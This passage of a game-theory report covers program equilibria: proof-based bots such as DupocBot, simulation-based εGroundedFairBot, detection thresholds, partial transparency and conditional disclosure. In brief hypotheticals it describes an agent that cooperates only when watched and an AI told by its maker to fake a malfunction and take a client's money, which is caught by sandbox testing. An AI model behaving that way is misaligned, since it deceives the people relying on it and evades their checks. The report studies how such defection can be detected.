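The result also holds when cooperation is only probable. Critch and colleagues describe a version of DupocBot that cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. The probability that two copies both cooperate is at least 2*q* − 1, which is 90% if *q* is 95%.

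In practice, the main difficulty is searching for a proof. The time needed to check every string in alphabetical order grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that the theorem holds whatever the search order, so a program could try a known proof of mutual cooperation first and finish in a fraction of a second. This shortcut works only if the programmers foresaw what kind of opponent their program would face.

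DupocBot also defects against a cooperative program whose code is too hard to analyse within the limit. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network. To get DupocBot to cooperate, an agent must therefore publish code that both cooperates and is easy to reason about.

### Surprising outcomes

CupodBot, or "cooperate unless proof of defection", defects if it finds a proof of at most *k* characters that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Unlike DupocBot, it never defects against a program that cooperates with it, but two CupodBots defect against each other when *k* is large. The bounded theorem applies with "defect" in place of "cooperate". A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by the theorem such a proof exists, and they find it.

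Critch and colleagues suggest that human institutions could behave in similar ways. Suppose two companies inspect each other's policies and staff, then sign a statement that both will cooperate. If each company's policy is to cooperate once it knows that the other will, signing the statement is enough to make it true, without any contract or penalty. But if two companies cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict defection, opening up to each other could make the prediction of defection self-fulfilling. Critch and colleagues advise such institutions to adopt policies like DupocBot's before revealing how they work. These are analogies rather than theorems about companies, whose managers can overrule policies in a way that nobody can overrule a submitted program.

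Even specialists can misjudge what short, fully readable programs will do. Critch and colleagues define a program called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They stated that it would cooperate with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every program when its limit on proof length is large enough. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. A proof that DIMCID defects shows that "I cooperate" is false, so it also proves the whole statement and leads DIMCID to defect. By the bounded theorem, it follows that such a proof exists whatever the opponent does.

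### DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. They considered a symmetry argument that the two programs are mirror images, so they should make opposite moves, and DupocBot can't be the one that cooperates because it is unexploitable. This argument is incomplete because the proof system might treat the symbols for "cooperate" and "defect" differently, in which case a short proof about one may have no equally short counterpart about the other.

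Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by building a symmetric proof system. It represents the two moves by the numbers 0 and 1, and its axioms don't specify which number stands for which move.

1. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot. If you swap the moves everywhere in that statement, including in the two programs' code, it becomes the statement that DupocBot defects against CupodBot. That is what CupodBot tries to prove.
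3. With the same limit *k*, the two searches therefore either both succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate while CupodBot defected. But DupocBot would then have proved that CupodBot cooperates, which would be false, and the system proves only true statements.
5. Both searches therefore fail, and each program falls back on its default. DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets −1.

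This holds for every value of *k*, and Duclaux and colleagues checked it in Lean. It settles the question for their proof system, though not for systems without the symmetry. With a large *k*, the outcomes are:

| | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|
| **DupocBot** | Both cooperate | DupocBot defects, CupodBot cooperates |
| **CupodBot** | CupodBot cooperates, DupocBot defects | Both defect |

### The cost of proving that a search failed

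In that match CupodBot does cooperate, so the statement DupocBot tried to prove is true. DupocBot fails to prove it because CupodBot cooperates only when its own search for a proof fails. To prove that CupodBot cooperates, DupocBot would have to show that there is no proof of at most *k* characters that DupocBot defects. For any given *k*, a long enough proof can show this by checking every candidate of at most *k* characters, but it may itself need more than *k* characters.

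Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that a proof of what a program does can be too long for a bounded search to find. When AntiBot plays against a copy of itself, it searches for a proof of at most *k* characters that AntiBot defects. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise, it defects. If the search succeeded, AntiBot would cooperate and the proof's conclusion would be false, which the proof system rules out. The search therefore fails and AntiBot defects, so "AntiBot defects" is true but has no proof of *k* characters or fewer. Proving what a program does after a failed search can take more characters than the search covered, and nobody knows how many more in general.

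This leaves the behaviour of a bounded PrudentBot uncertain. PrudentBot must prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. DupocBot defects against DefectBot because its search for a proof of cooperation fails, so PrudentBot must prove that this search fails. When proofs could be any length, PrudentBot could do this by assuming consistency. A bounded PrudentBot would need a proof that fits within its own limit.

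PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot and with its own copies if the necessary proofs fit; otherwise, all of them defect. Duclaux and colleagues found that showing the proofs fit would also answer the open question of whether a proof system can show, in about *n* characters, that it contains no contradiction of *n* characters or fewer. Logicians know that such a proof needs at least some positive power of *n* characters, but not whether about *n* would be enough.

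### Running the opponent's program

A program can avoid proofs by running its opponent's code and copying the resulting move. This works against CooperateBot and DefectBot, but two such programs would keep running each other and never reach a move.

εGroundedFairBot, which Oesterheld proposed in 2019, breaks this loop by occasionally cooperating without looking:

```
EpsilonGroundedFairBot(opponent_code):
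    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run opponent(EpsilonGroundedFairBot) and copy its move
```

When two of these programs meet, each run stops with probability ε and otherwise starts another run. The chain ends with probability 1. The last run cooperates and every earlier run copies that move, so both players cooperate.

The probability that a chain has exactly *n* runs is (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ε. Every chain has a first run, which starts another chain of the same kind with probability 1 − ε. The average length *m* therefore satisfies *m* = 1 + (1 − ε)*m*, which gives *m* = 1/ε. With ε = 0.1, each player's program needs 10 runs on average, counting the first. About 12% of chains have more than 20 runs, and about 0.5% have more than 50.

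A higher ε makes the chains shorter but gives the other player more reason to defect. Suppose the other player submits a program that cooperates with εGroundedFairBot with probability *c*. εGroundedFairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*c*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a player gains 3 if the other side cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating, so the other player's average payoff is

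3[ε + (1 − ε)*c*] − *c* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*c*.

If ε is below 2/3, this rises with *c*, so the other player does best by always cooperating, which gives 2. If ε is exactly 2/3, every value of *c* gives 2. If ε is above 2/3, defecting gives a higher payoff. Two copies are therefore in equilibrium if ε is above 0 and at most 2/3. Oesterheld gives the same bound for payoffs that are each 1 higher, a difference that doesn't affect which choice is better. He also lets the two players choose different values of ε, as long as both are at most 2/3 and at least one is above 0.

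With ε = 0.1, a player who submits DefectBot against εGroundedFairBot gets only 0.3 on average. The player can't write a program that cooperates when simulated and defects in the real game, because the program receives the same input in both cases, εGroundedFairBot's code, and so can't tell which run is real.

Unlike DupocBot, εGroundedFairBot is exploitable, because it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. With ε = 0.1, it loses 0.1 on average against DefectBot. Reducing ε to 0.01 cuts the loss to 0.01 but raises the average number of runs to 100. But the program needs no proofs, and Cooper and colleagues point out that it is easy to write and works even when the opponent's code is hard to interpret.

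### The limits of simulation

With three players, the chains of runs can branch. Suppose each run cooperates immediately with probability ε and otherwise runs both of the other programs. With ε = 0.1, each run starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the process ends only about one time in nine.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting each program use a list of random numbers to decide in advance how many levels of simulation to run. The program then gives a shortened list to the programs it simulates, so that they stop sooner. If all the programs read from the same list, the players can sustain any payoffs they could reach by coordinating their moves, provided that everyone gets more than their minimax payoff. This nearly matches what Tennenholtz achieved by comparing the programs' texts.

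Without shared random numbers, simulation achieves less. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates have 30 gold pieces and get 10 each if all cooperate. Pirate 1 can defect and take 14. The others can prevent this only if both hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9.

Pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout any one set of simulations. The other two programs run separate simulations with separate random numbers, so each independently has a 3/4 chance of finding that pirate 1 defects. If they respond to this result by hiring a lawyer, both do so only 9 times in 16, and pirate 1 gets 10.75 on average. If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 gets about 10.66. Both are better than 10, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium for these programs. If the programs shared random numbers, the other two would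 get the same result and could hire their lawyers together.

Cooper and colleagues prove that, without shared randomness, programs based on simulation cannot always sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. Exactly which outcomes they can sustain is an open question. But they can sustain all of them in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate effects, one for each player's move. The Prisoner's Dilemma used here is such a game, since cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3.

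### Which programs cooperate with one another

Robust programs would be of little use if players had to agree beforehand on which one to run. Oesterheld therefore checked every pairing of DupocBot, PrudentBot, εGroundedFairBot and CIMCIC. CIMCIC, another program from Critch and colleagues, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. He found that every pair cooperates and forms an equilibrium, provided that 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and PrudentBot makes a small allowance for εGroundedFairBot.

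A program that uses proofs can cooperate with one that uses simulation, as DupocBot does with εGroundedFairBot. If there is a proof that εGroundedFairBot cooperates, DupocBot cooperates. If DupocBot cooperates, so does εGroundedFairBot, because it either cooperates outright or copies DupocBot's move. So if there is a proof that εGroundedFairBot cooperates, then it does cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

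εGroundedFairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, so Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot requires only a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with at least some chosen probability. If ε is 0.1, PrudentBot can cooperate with εGroundedFairBot only when that chosen probability is at most 0.9. A stricter PrudentBot would defect, and εGroundedFairBot would then cooperate only one time in ten.

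Oesterheld assumes that the programs can search proofs of any length. Two DupocBots still cooperate when proof length is limited, if the limit is large enough, and Critch and colleagues proved the same for DupocBot and CIMCIC. Whether PrudentBot cooperates with DupocBot, CIMCIC and its own copies depends on the open question about the length of consistency proofs. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the four.

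## How much must an agent reveal before others can rely on it?

DupocBot, PrudentBot and εGroundedFairBot all need their opponent's complete source code. A counterparty usually has much less information, such as a few past dealings, an auditor's report or the name of the firm that built the agent. Whether that is enough depends on how well it distinguishes agents that will cooperate from those that won't.

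### Detection thresholds

Suppose two players each submit a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither program sees the other's code, but each has an alarm that sounds with probability *d* if the other program always defects. For now, assume the alarm never sounds for a cooperative program. A conditional cooperator is a program that defects if its alarm sounds and otherwise cooperates.

Two conditional cooperators get 2 each. If one player switches to DefectBot, that player gets 0 when the alarm sounds and 3 when it doesn't, or 3(1 − *d*) on average. Switching doesn't pay if

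2 ≥ 3(1 − *d*), that is, if *d* ≥ 1/3.

An alarm that misses two defectors in three is therefore good enough, because a defector loses 2 if the alarm sounds and gains only 1 if it doesn't. If a player who cooperates gives up *c* and the other player gains *b*, the alarm must catch a fraction *c*/*b* of defectors, so it must catch a larger share when there is less to gain from cooperation. When *c* is 1 and *b* is 1.25, it must catch 80%.

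Now suppose the alarm also sounds for a conditional cooperator with probability *f*. Two conditional cooperators then each cooperate with probability 1 − *f*, and each gets 3(1 − *f*) − (1 − *f*) = 2(1 − *f*) on average. DefectBot still gets 3(1 − *d*), so the condition becomes

2(1 − *f*) ≥ 3(1 − *d*), that is, *d* ≥ 1/3 + 2*f*/3.

| False-alarm rate *f* | Lowest detection rate *d* that sustains cooperation | Each player's average payoff |
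|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 1.8 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.6 |

In other words, the alarm must stay silent for defectors at most two-thirds as often as it does for cooperators. An alarm that sounds for 90% of defectors fails this test if it also sounds for 90% of cooperators.

A player who plans to defect will choose the defecting program that is hardest to detect, so the relevant *d* is the detection rate for that program, which may be far lower than the rate for DefectBot. If a player can get past the alarm by adding a few lines to DefectBot, *d* is 0, even if the alarm always catches the original.

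### Translucent players

People can also give themselves away before they act. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, call players translucent if others may notice a change of plan and respond to it. In their example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a reward *r*, and being sued costs *p*. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the decision leaks to the other firm with probability ε. If a firm that learns of a coming lawsuit will sue too, planning to sue gains *r* and costs *p*ε on average. Neither firm sues if *p*ε is greater than *r*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, *r* is 1 and *p* is 3, so ε must be above 1/3, the same threshold as for an alarm that gives no false alarms. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might both benefit from spying on each other.

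In a program game, every player can read the others' programs. Halpern and Pass drop this assumption and require only that each player have a belief about what the others would do if that player changed plans. They assume that each player is rational, believes the others would stay rational even if that player changed plans, and believes that the others believe this too. These assumptions rule out a move only if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some other move.

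Cooperation and defection both pass this test. Cooperation can bring 2 while defection can bring as little as 0, and defection can bring 3 while cooperation can bring −1. If players instead believe that changing their plan wouldn't change the other player's move, only defection passes. Translucency thus allows rational players to cooperate if they hold suitable beliefs, but it doesn't ensure that they hold them.

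Capraro and Halpern (2014), in *Translucent Players*, use this idea to explain why so many people cooperate in one-shot experiments. Their typical cooperator expects the other player to cooperate with probability β. The cooperator also believes that the other player would notice a switch to defection with probability α, and would then defect. Cooperating yields 3β − 1 on average and defecting yields 3(1 − α)β, so cooperating is at least as good if

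3αβ ≥ 1.

If the player is sure that the other intends to cooperate, α must be at least 1/3. If the player thinks the chance of this is only 50%, α must be at least 2/3. If β is below 1/3, no amount of visibility is enough.

One objection is that laboratory subjects usually play anonymously over computers, where nobody can see a guilty face. Capraro and Halpern reply that people bring their beliefs from everyday life, where others often notice and remember such signs. They cite experiments in which pictures of watching eyes led people to litter less and give more to a common pool. These results fit the theory, but an ordinary concern for reputation would also explain them.

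The theory also fits several patterns in how people play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, people cooperate more when the benefit is larger and less when the cost is larger, as the condition predicts. In the Public Goods game, each of *N* players has a dollar to keep or put into a pool, and every dollar in the pool pays each player a fixed amount. Suppose each of the others might independently notice a player's decision to keep the dollar, and would then keep theirs. If the fixed amount is 50 cents, the same reasoning shows that contributing is worthwhile when αβ is at least 1/(*N* − 1). This threshold is 1/2 in a group of three but only 1/10 in a group of eleven, because more people might notice. In experiments, people contribute more in larger groups. But without measurements of α and β, the theory predicts only the direction of these effects, not their size.

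In this account, it makes no difference whether the other player would actually notice a defection. Someone who wrongly believes they are being watched will cooperate, but may stop once they learn they aren't. A counterparty that has to rely on a software agent is safer considering its own actual chance of detecting a defector, since the agent's principal may know that chance.

### Program games with partial transparency

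Duclaux and colleagues extend program games to agents with partial knowledge of each other. The players choose from a fixed list of programs that both know and that always includes CooperateBot and DefectBot. Each program receives a belief about its opponent instead of the opponent's code. This belief assigns a probability to each program on the list.

A transparency map assigns a belief to each possible opponent. The belief that player 2's program receives when player 1 submits program π is τ₂(π). Under full transparency, τ₂(π) gives π a probability of 1, and with no transparency, it is the same for every π. Maps in between can represent partial information, such as what a player learns by querying an AI model or by knowing that two agents come from the same company.

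The central idea is the undetectable deviation, a change in what an agent does that leaves everything its counterparty can observe unchanged. Player 1 has undetectable deviations if, for every program π that player 1 might submit, every belief μ that it might receive and every move *x*, there is a program ρ on the list such that

- τ₂(ρ) = τ₂(π), so player 2's program can't tell ρ from π, and
- ρ makes move *x* when it receives μ.

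The definition for player 2 is the same with the roles reversed. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the base game, where "pure" means that the players don't randomise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection.

The proof starts with any pure program equilibrium, in which player 1 submits π₁, player 2 submits π₂, and the programs make moves *a*₁ and *a*₂.

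1. Let μ be the belief that π₁ receives about π₂, and let *x* be player 1's best reply to *a*₂ in the base game.
2. Player 1 has undetectable deviations, so some program ρ looks the same as π₁ to player 2's program and makes move *x* when it receives μ.
3. Suppose player 1 submits ρ instead of π₁. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it still makes move *a*₂. Player 2 hasn't changed programs, so ρ receives μ and makes move *x*.
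4. Player 1 now gets the highest payoff available against *a*₂. But in equilibrium no switch brings a gain, so *a*₁ must already have been a best reply to *a*₂.
5. The same argument shows that *a*₂ is a best reply to *a*₁, so the two moves are a Nash equilibrium of the base game.

Conversely, for any pure Nash equilibrium of the base game, each player can submit a program that always makes their equilibrium move. These programs do not use information about the opponent, so a player who switches programs changes only their own move, which brings no gain in a Nash equilibrium.

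### Disclosure that reveals behaviour

The theorem implies that disclosure can build trust only if it reveals something about what the agent will do. Suppose a company publishes a million lines of its agent's code but withholds a settings file containing a number that determines whether the agent keeps its agreements. If the published code works with either setting, the company can switch the agent from cooperation to defection without any visible change. Publishing the code then gives a self-interested counterparty no reason to cooperate, though revealing the number might.

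Testing an agent from outside leaves a similar gap, because the agent may behave differently on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Duclaux and colleagues also compare their theorem to the principle in employment economics that an extra source of information can improve a contract only if the employer learns something new from it about what the worker did.

Cooperation isn't guaranteed even if every switch away from DefectBot is detectable. Suppose player 2's program can recognise DefectBot but can't tell the other programs apart, one of which is a disguised DefectBot. Player 1 can't switch away from DefectBot unnoticed, so the theorem's condition fails. But if player 1 has a cooperative program, they can still switch to the disguised DefectBot unnoticed and gain 1, so cooperation is no more stable than before.

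### An experiment with eight programs

To see what happens between no transparency and full transparency, Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria for a list of eight programs, using the same payoffs as this report. Four of the programs are CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. The other four test how the opponent treats other programs:

| Program | Cooperates if its opponent... |
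|---|---|
| TitForTatBot | cooperates with CooperateBot |
| DBot | defects against DefectBot |
| OBot | cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| EBot | defects against DefectBot, and cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent's move |

Under full transparency, the equilibria fall into three groups. In the first, both players always cooperate and get 2 each. In the second, each player chooses at random between CooperateBot, OBot and EBot. Both cooperate 11 times in 18, and each gets 1.5 on average. In the third, both always defect. DupocBot is the only program that both players use in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and each submits it with probability at least 1/9.

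In one of these equilibria, each player submits CooperateBot two-thirds of the time and DupocBot one-third of the time. A player who switches to DefectBot exploits CooperateBot but earns nothing against DupocBot, for an average of 2, the same as from cooperating. The threshold is again 1/3, so one program in three must be able to detect a defector, and the rest can cooperate unconditionally.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs meet at random and become more common if they earn more than average. They started 1,000 populations with random shares of the eight programs, and all 1,000 ended in full cooperation, even though mutual defection was still an equilibrium. In 955 of them, DupocBot survived alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot.

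Under partial transparency, each program assigns a probability to every opponent it might be facing. It adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total reaches a cut-off called its caution. For example, suppose the partial-transparency version of DupocBot has a caution of 0.8 and assigns probability 0.5 to DupocBot, 0.35 to TitForTatBot and 0.15 to DefectBot. It would cooperate with the first two, whose probabilities add up to 0.85, so it cooperates. Unlike the original, this version is exploitable, because the real opponent may be one to which it assigned a low probability.

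The beliefs give most weight to programs that resemble the real opponent. Duclaux and colleagues measured resemblance in two ways. The behavioural measure is the number of programs on the list that the two programs being compared treat differently. The syntactic measure is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the length of the code. They defined transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes on average, so 0 means a program learns nothing and 1 means it can identify its opponent.

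With a caution of 0.8 and the behavioural measure, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. The uncertainty that remains at this point is about as large as that of a choice between three equally likely programs. The other levels of caution have similar thresholds:

| Caution | Transparency needed (behavioural) | Transparency needed (syntactic) |
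|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Programs that demand certainty before cooperating need full transparency. At every lower level of transparency, the beliefs in this experiment give every program on the list, including DefectBot, at least a small probability. The experiment's version of DupocBot would defect against DefectBot, so with a caution of 1 it always defects at these lower levels.

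The syntactic measure works about as well as the behavioural one. This is consistent with the lesson that disclosure must reveal behaviour, because with only eight programs on the list, knowing roughly what a program's code looks like also reveals a good deal about what it does. If players could write their own programs, they could add a defector whose code closely resembles DupocBot's, and the syntactic evidence would be less informative.

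### How far the thresholds depend on the set-up

The 0.48 figure applies to these eight programs, which are all equally cautious, and may not hold for others. Duclaux and colleagues also tested lists of seven, ten and twelve programs, but only under full transparency. The same three levels of cooperation appeared each time. Every simulated population reached full cooperation with seven or twelve programs, and 97.5% did with ten. The list of ten includes a "troll" that cooperates with every program except DupocBot. This helps DefectBot, which gets 3 from the troll while DupocBot gets 0. In some populations DupocBot became so rare that they stayed near full defection for a very long time.

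The results also depend on Duclaux and colleagues' assumption that DupocBot defects against DBot and EBot because the necessary proofs are too long for it to find. Nobody knows whether it does, because that depends on the open question about the length of consistency proofs. If the proofs do fit within DupocBot's limit, these pairs cooperate instead. Under full transparency this changes little, since 95.9% of populations still reach full cooperation.

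The convention matters more under partial transparency. High transparency still leads to full cooperation if the proofs fit, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher levels of caution, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, then disappear and return as transparency rises. The finding that high transparency sustains cooperation is therefore more secure than the finding that cooperation jumps suddenly at a threshold. No one has proved that more transparency always helps. It changes the information every program receives, so it may also change how cooperative programs behave.

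### Cooperation based on similarity

Agents may need far less than a belief about every possible program. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study two agents that see a single number measuring how different they are. A trusted mediator might supply the number, or the agents might notice that they come from the same code base.

In their main example, each player chooses a threshold θ for its agent. Each agent sees the distance between the two thresholds plus its own separately drawn random error between 0 and 1, and cooperates if the total is at most its threshold. If the thresholds are 1/2 and 3/4, the distance is 1/4. The first agent then cooperates if its error is at most 1/4, which has probability 1/4, and the second cooperates if its error is at most 1/2, which has probability 1/2.

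If both players choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate. Suppose player 1 lowers the threshold to 1 − *x*, where *x* is at most 1/2. The distance is now *x*, and the change affects player 1's agent twice, because it sees a larger number and also applies a stricter threshold. It cooperates with probability 1 − 2*x*, while player 2's agent cooperates with probability 1 − *x*. With the payoffs used here, player 1 gets

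3(1 − *x*) − (1 − 2*x*) = 2 − *x*.

Player 1 therefore loses by defecting even slightly more often. With a threshold of 1/2, player 1's agent always defects, and player 2's agent responds by defecting half the time, which is a detection rate of 1/2, above 1/3. Lowering the threshold further only makes player 2's agent defect more.

Two players who both choose a threshold of 0.3 are also in equilibrium, although their agents cooperate only 30% of the time. If player 1 raises the threshold to 0.4, the distance grows by the same 0.1, so player 1's agent cooperates as often as before, but player 2's agent cooperates only 20% of the time. The players can therefore get stuck at any level of cooperation, including none, but in each of these equilibria both cooperate equally often. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show more generally that if the measure of difference meets a few conditions, such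 as being lowest for exact copies, the best equilibrium in games like the Prisoner's Dilemma gives both players the same payoff. By contrast, Tennenholtz's theorem for fully transparent programs allows equilibria in which one player gets 8/3 and the other gets nothing.

They also prove that a suitable number can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than their minimax payoff, even if the number can only be 0 or 1. In the proof, the number is 0 if both players submitted the agreed policies and 1 otherwise. Each agent therefore needs only one bit of information, but the mediator that produces it must be able to examine both policies and report honestly. The mediator makes the same comparison that CliqueBot makes itself. If the number is always the same, only the equilibria of the base game remain, as in the theorem about undetectable deviations. For the same reason, a shared code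 base would be weak evidence if each principal could give its copy different instructions.

One advantage of a single number is that machine learning systems can use it. Under full transparency, at least one of the two neural networks would have to take as input a network at least as large as itself. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues knew of no project that had trained general-purpose networks to do this. In their experiments, two networks that started from random settings and took turns learning the best response to each other generally ended up defecting. When the researchers first trained the networks to cooperate with copies of themselves and defect against random opponents, the networks learned to cooperate part of the time.

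### Disclosing private information conditionally

An agent may also hold private facts that would help its counterparty cooperate but could be used against the agent. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, illustrate this with two countries on the verge of war. Country 1 offers to divide a territory, and country 2 accepts or fights. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak.

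DiGiovanni and Clifton leave the numbers open, but suppose the territory is worth 1, fighting costs each side 0.1, and country 2 wins with probability 0.7 if it is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. War is then worth 0.6 to a strong country 2 and 0.2 to a weak one. If country 1 thinks there is a one in four chance that country 2 is strong, it has two sensible offers:

- Offering 0.6 avoids war in either case and leaves country 1 with 0.4.
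- Offering 0.2 leaves it with 0.8 if country 2 is weak. If country 2 is strong, the result is a war worth 0.2 to country 1. The average is 0.65.

Country 1 offers 0.2, so the two countries fight whenever country 2 is strong. A strong country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, and country 1 would then offer 0.6. But country 2 can get 0.6 by fighting, and the inspectors would also discover a weak point in its defences. Country 1 would attack that point only if it knew where it was, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a successful attack. So country 2 keeps the inspectors out, and the two countries lose a total of 0.2 in an avoidable war.

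DiGiovanni and Clifton solve the problem by making disclosure conditional. Each player submits a device, like the lawyers in Kalai and colleagues' model, that reads the other players' devices and then determines what the player discloses and how it acts. Country 2's device could admit the inspectors only if country 1's device commits country 1 to leave the weak point alone and to offer 0.7 to a strong country 2 and 0.2 to a weak one. A strong country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and country 1 gets 0.3 instead of 0.2. A weak country 2 still gets 0.2.

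They prove that such devices can sustain every feasible set of payoffs that gives each player, whatever their private information, at least as much as they could secure while the others punished them. This includes every efficient outcome, meaning one that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. If a player submits a different device, the others share their information among themselves and carry out the punishment. They withhold the information from that player, who might otherwise be able to use it to escape the punishment. The theorem also requires verifiable disclosures, so that a player can stay silent but can't lie.

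The devices in the theorem share CliqueBot's weakness of recognising only one another. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore adapted εGroundedFairBot into a program that usually discloses and cooperates only if the other programs do. With a small probability ε, it does both without checking. Another player can exploit this by switching to a different program, but gains at most about 2% of the largest payoff in the game when ε = 0.01, and about 23% when ε = 0.1.

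Publishing an agent's source code may also reveal facts that its principal wants to disclose only conditionally. A counterparty that reads the code learns them without having to reveal anything in return. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the private data in a separate module, so that a player can publish its strategy without the data. Alternatively, copies of the agents could inspect each other inside a sealed environment that releases only what the devices agreed to disclose. DiGiovanni and Clifton regard all this as an ideal to work towards, since no human institution or AI system had the necessary transparency and powers of commitment when they wrote.

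## Is a predictable agent a trustworthy one?

Few agents can disclose as much as these schemes require, so a counterparty usually must judge an agent by its record. A regular record makes the agent's next move easy to forecast, but inferring trustworthiness from that forecast takes several more steps, some of which are weak.

### From a regular record to a good disposition

Written out in full, the argument is:

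1. The agent has cooperated in every encounter on record.
2. An agent that has always acted one way will act the same way next time.
3. So the agent will cooperate next time.
4. An agent that cooperates this regularly is disposed to cooperate with those who rely on it, even when defecting would pay more.
5. So the agent is trustworthy.

DefectBot is perfectly predictable but fails at premise 1. Predictability supports only premise 2, and does nothing for an agent whose record is bad.

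An absent-minded altruist has good will toward everyone but lacks competence, so it cooperates only 80% of the time, at random. A counterparty that cooperates with the altruist gets 0.8 × 3 − 1 = 1.4 on average, while one that cooperates with DefectBot gets −1. A forecaster would be right about DefectBot every time and about the altruist only 80% of the time, so ranking the two by predictability puts the worse partner first.

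A third agent cooperates whenever someone is watching and defects otherwise. Its visible record is perfect, so premise 1 seems to hold, but premise 2 fails the first time the agent meets a counterparty unobserved. Premise 4 is false even while people are watching, because the agent, like a would-be thief near a guard, is only avoiding the consequences of being caught.

Some evidence from studies of people supports premise 2. According to *(Mis)perceiving cooperativeness*, how someone behaves in one cooperative game helps predict how they will behave in others. People who donate to charity are also more cooperative in many later experiments, though not all. Premise 4 is harder to defend because an agent may have other reasons to cooperate, and being predictable can give it one.

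### How predictability creates an incentive

Suppose the counterparty forecasts the agent's move correctly with probability *a*, whichever move it is, and then makes the move it expects from the agent. With the payoffs used here, the agent gets 3*a* − 1 on average by cooperating and 3(1 − *a*) by defecting. Cooperating is at least as good if

3*a* − 1 ≥ 3 − 3*a*, that is, if *a* ≥ 2/3.

An entirely selfish agent will therefore cooperate if others can correctly forecast its moves two-thirds of the time and respond in kind. The forecasts needn't be very good, since random guesses would be right half the time.

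For the same reason, its cooperation reveals little about its character. If selfish and well-disposed agents both cooperate under these conditions, seeing the agent cooperate should not change a counterparty's estimate of which kind it is. Cooperation is better evidence of good will when the agent has nothing to gain by it.

In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, Gambetta and Przepiorka (2014) found that people distinguish natural generosity from generosity that may be strategic. Subjects chose between a generous and a mean split of some money. Some knew beforehand that another person would later decide whether to trust them in a game, and that their choice might matter. The others didn't know. A generous choice won more trust when it was reliably revealed and made by someone who didn't know about the game than when it could have been strategic or a lie. Subjects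 who had been mean lied about it when they could, and were then untrustworthy in the game.

### Paying to predict

Forecasts usually take resources to make. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which one player can give up some of their payoff to learn the other's move in advance.

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and is thinking of letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the AI cooperates, it earns $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have instructed it to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Alice expects this and declines, so neither side gains anything.

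Bobble then shares part of the AI's source code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the AI in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and find out what it will do. She then trusts Bobble only if the AI cooperates in the test. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

| | Bobble's AI cooperates | Bobble's AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts without checking** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
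| **Alice walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice pays to simulate** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate, and she would be wasting her money. If she never simulated, Bobble would defect. So both randomise in the cooperative equilibrium. Let δ be the probability that Bobble defects and *s* the probability that Alice simulates when she doesn't trust blindly.

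- Alice gets 25(1 − δ) − 100δ by trusting blindly and 25(1 − δ) − 7 by simulating. These are equal when δ = 0.07.
- Bobble gets 25 by cooperating and 150(1 − *s*) by defecting. These are equal when *s* = 5/6.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. Bobble's AI cooperates 93% of the time although Bobble is completely selfish, so even a long cooperative record here would show only that Alice's checks work.

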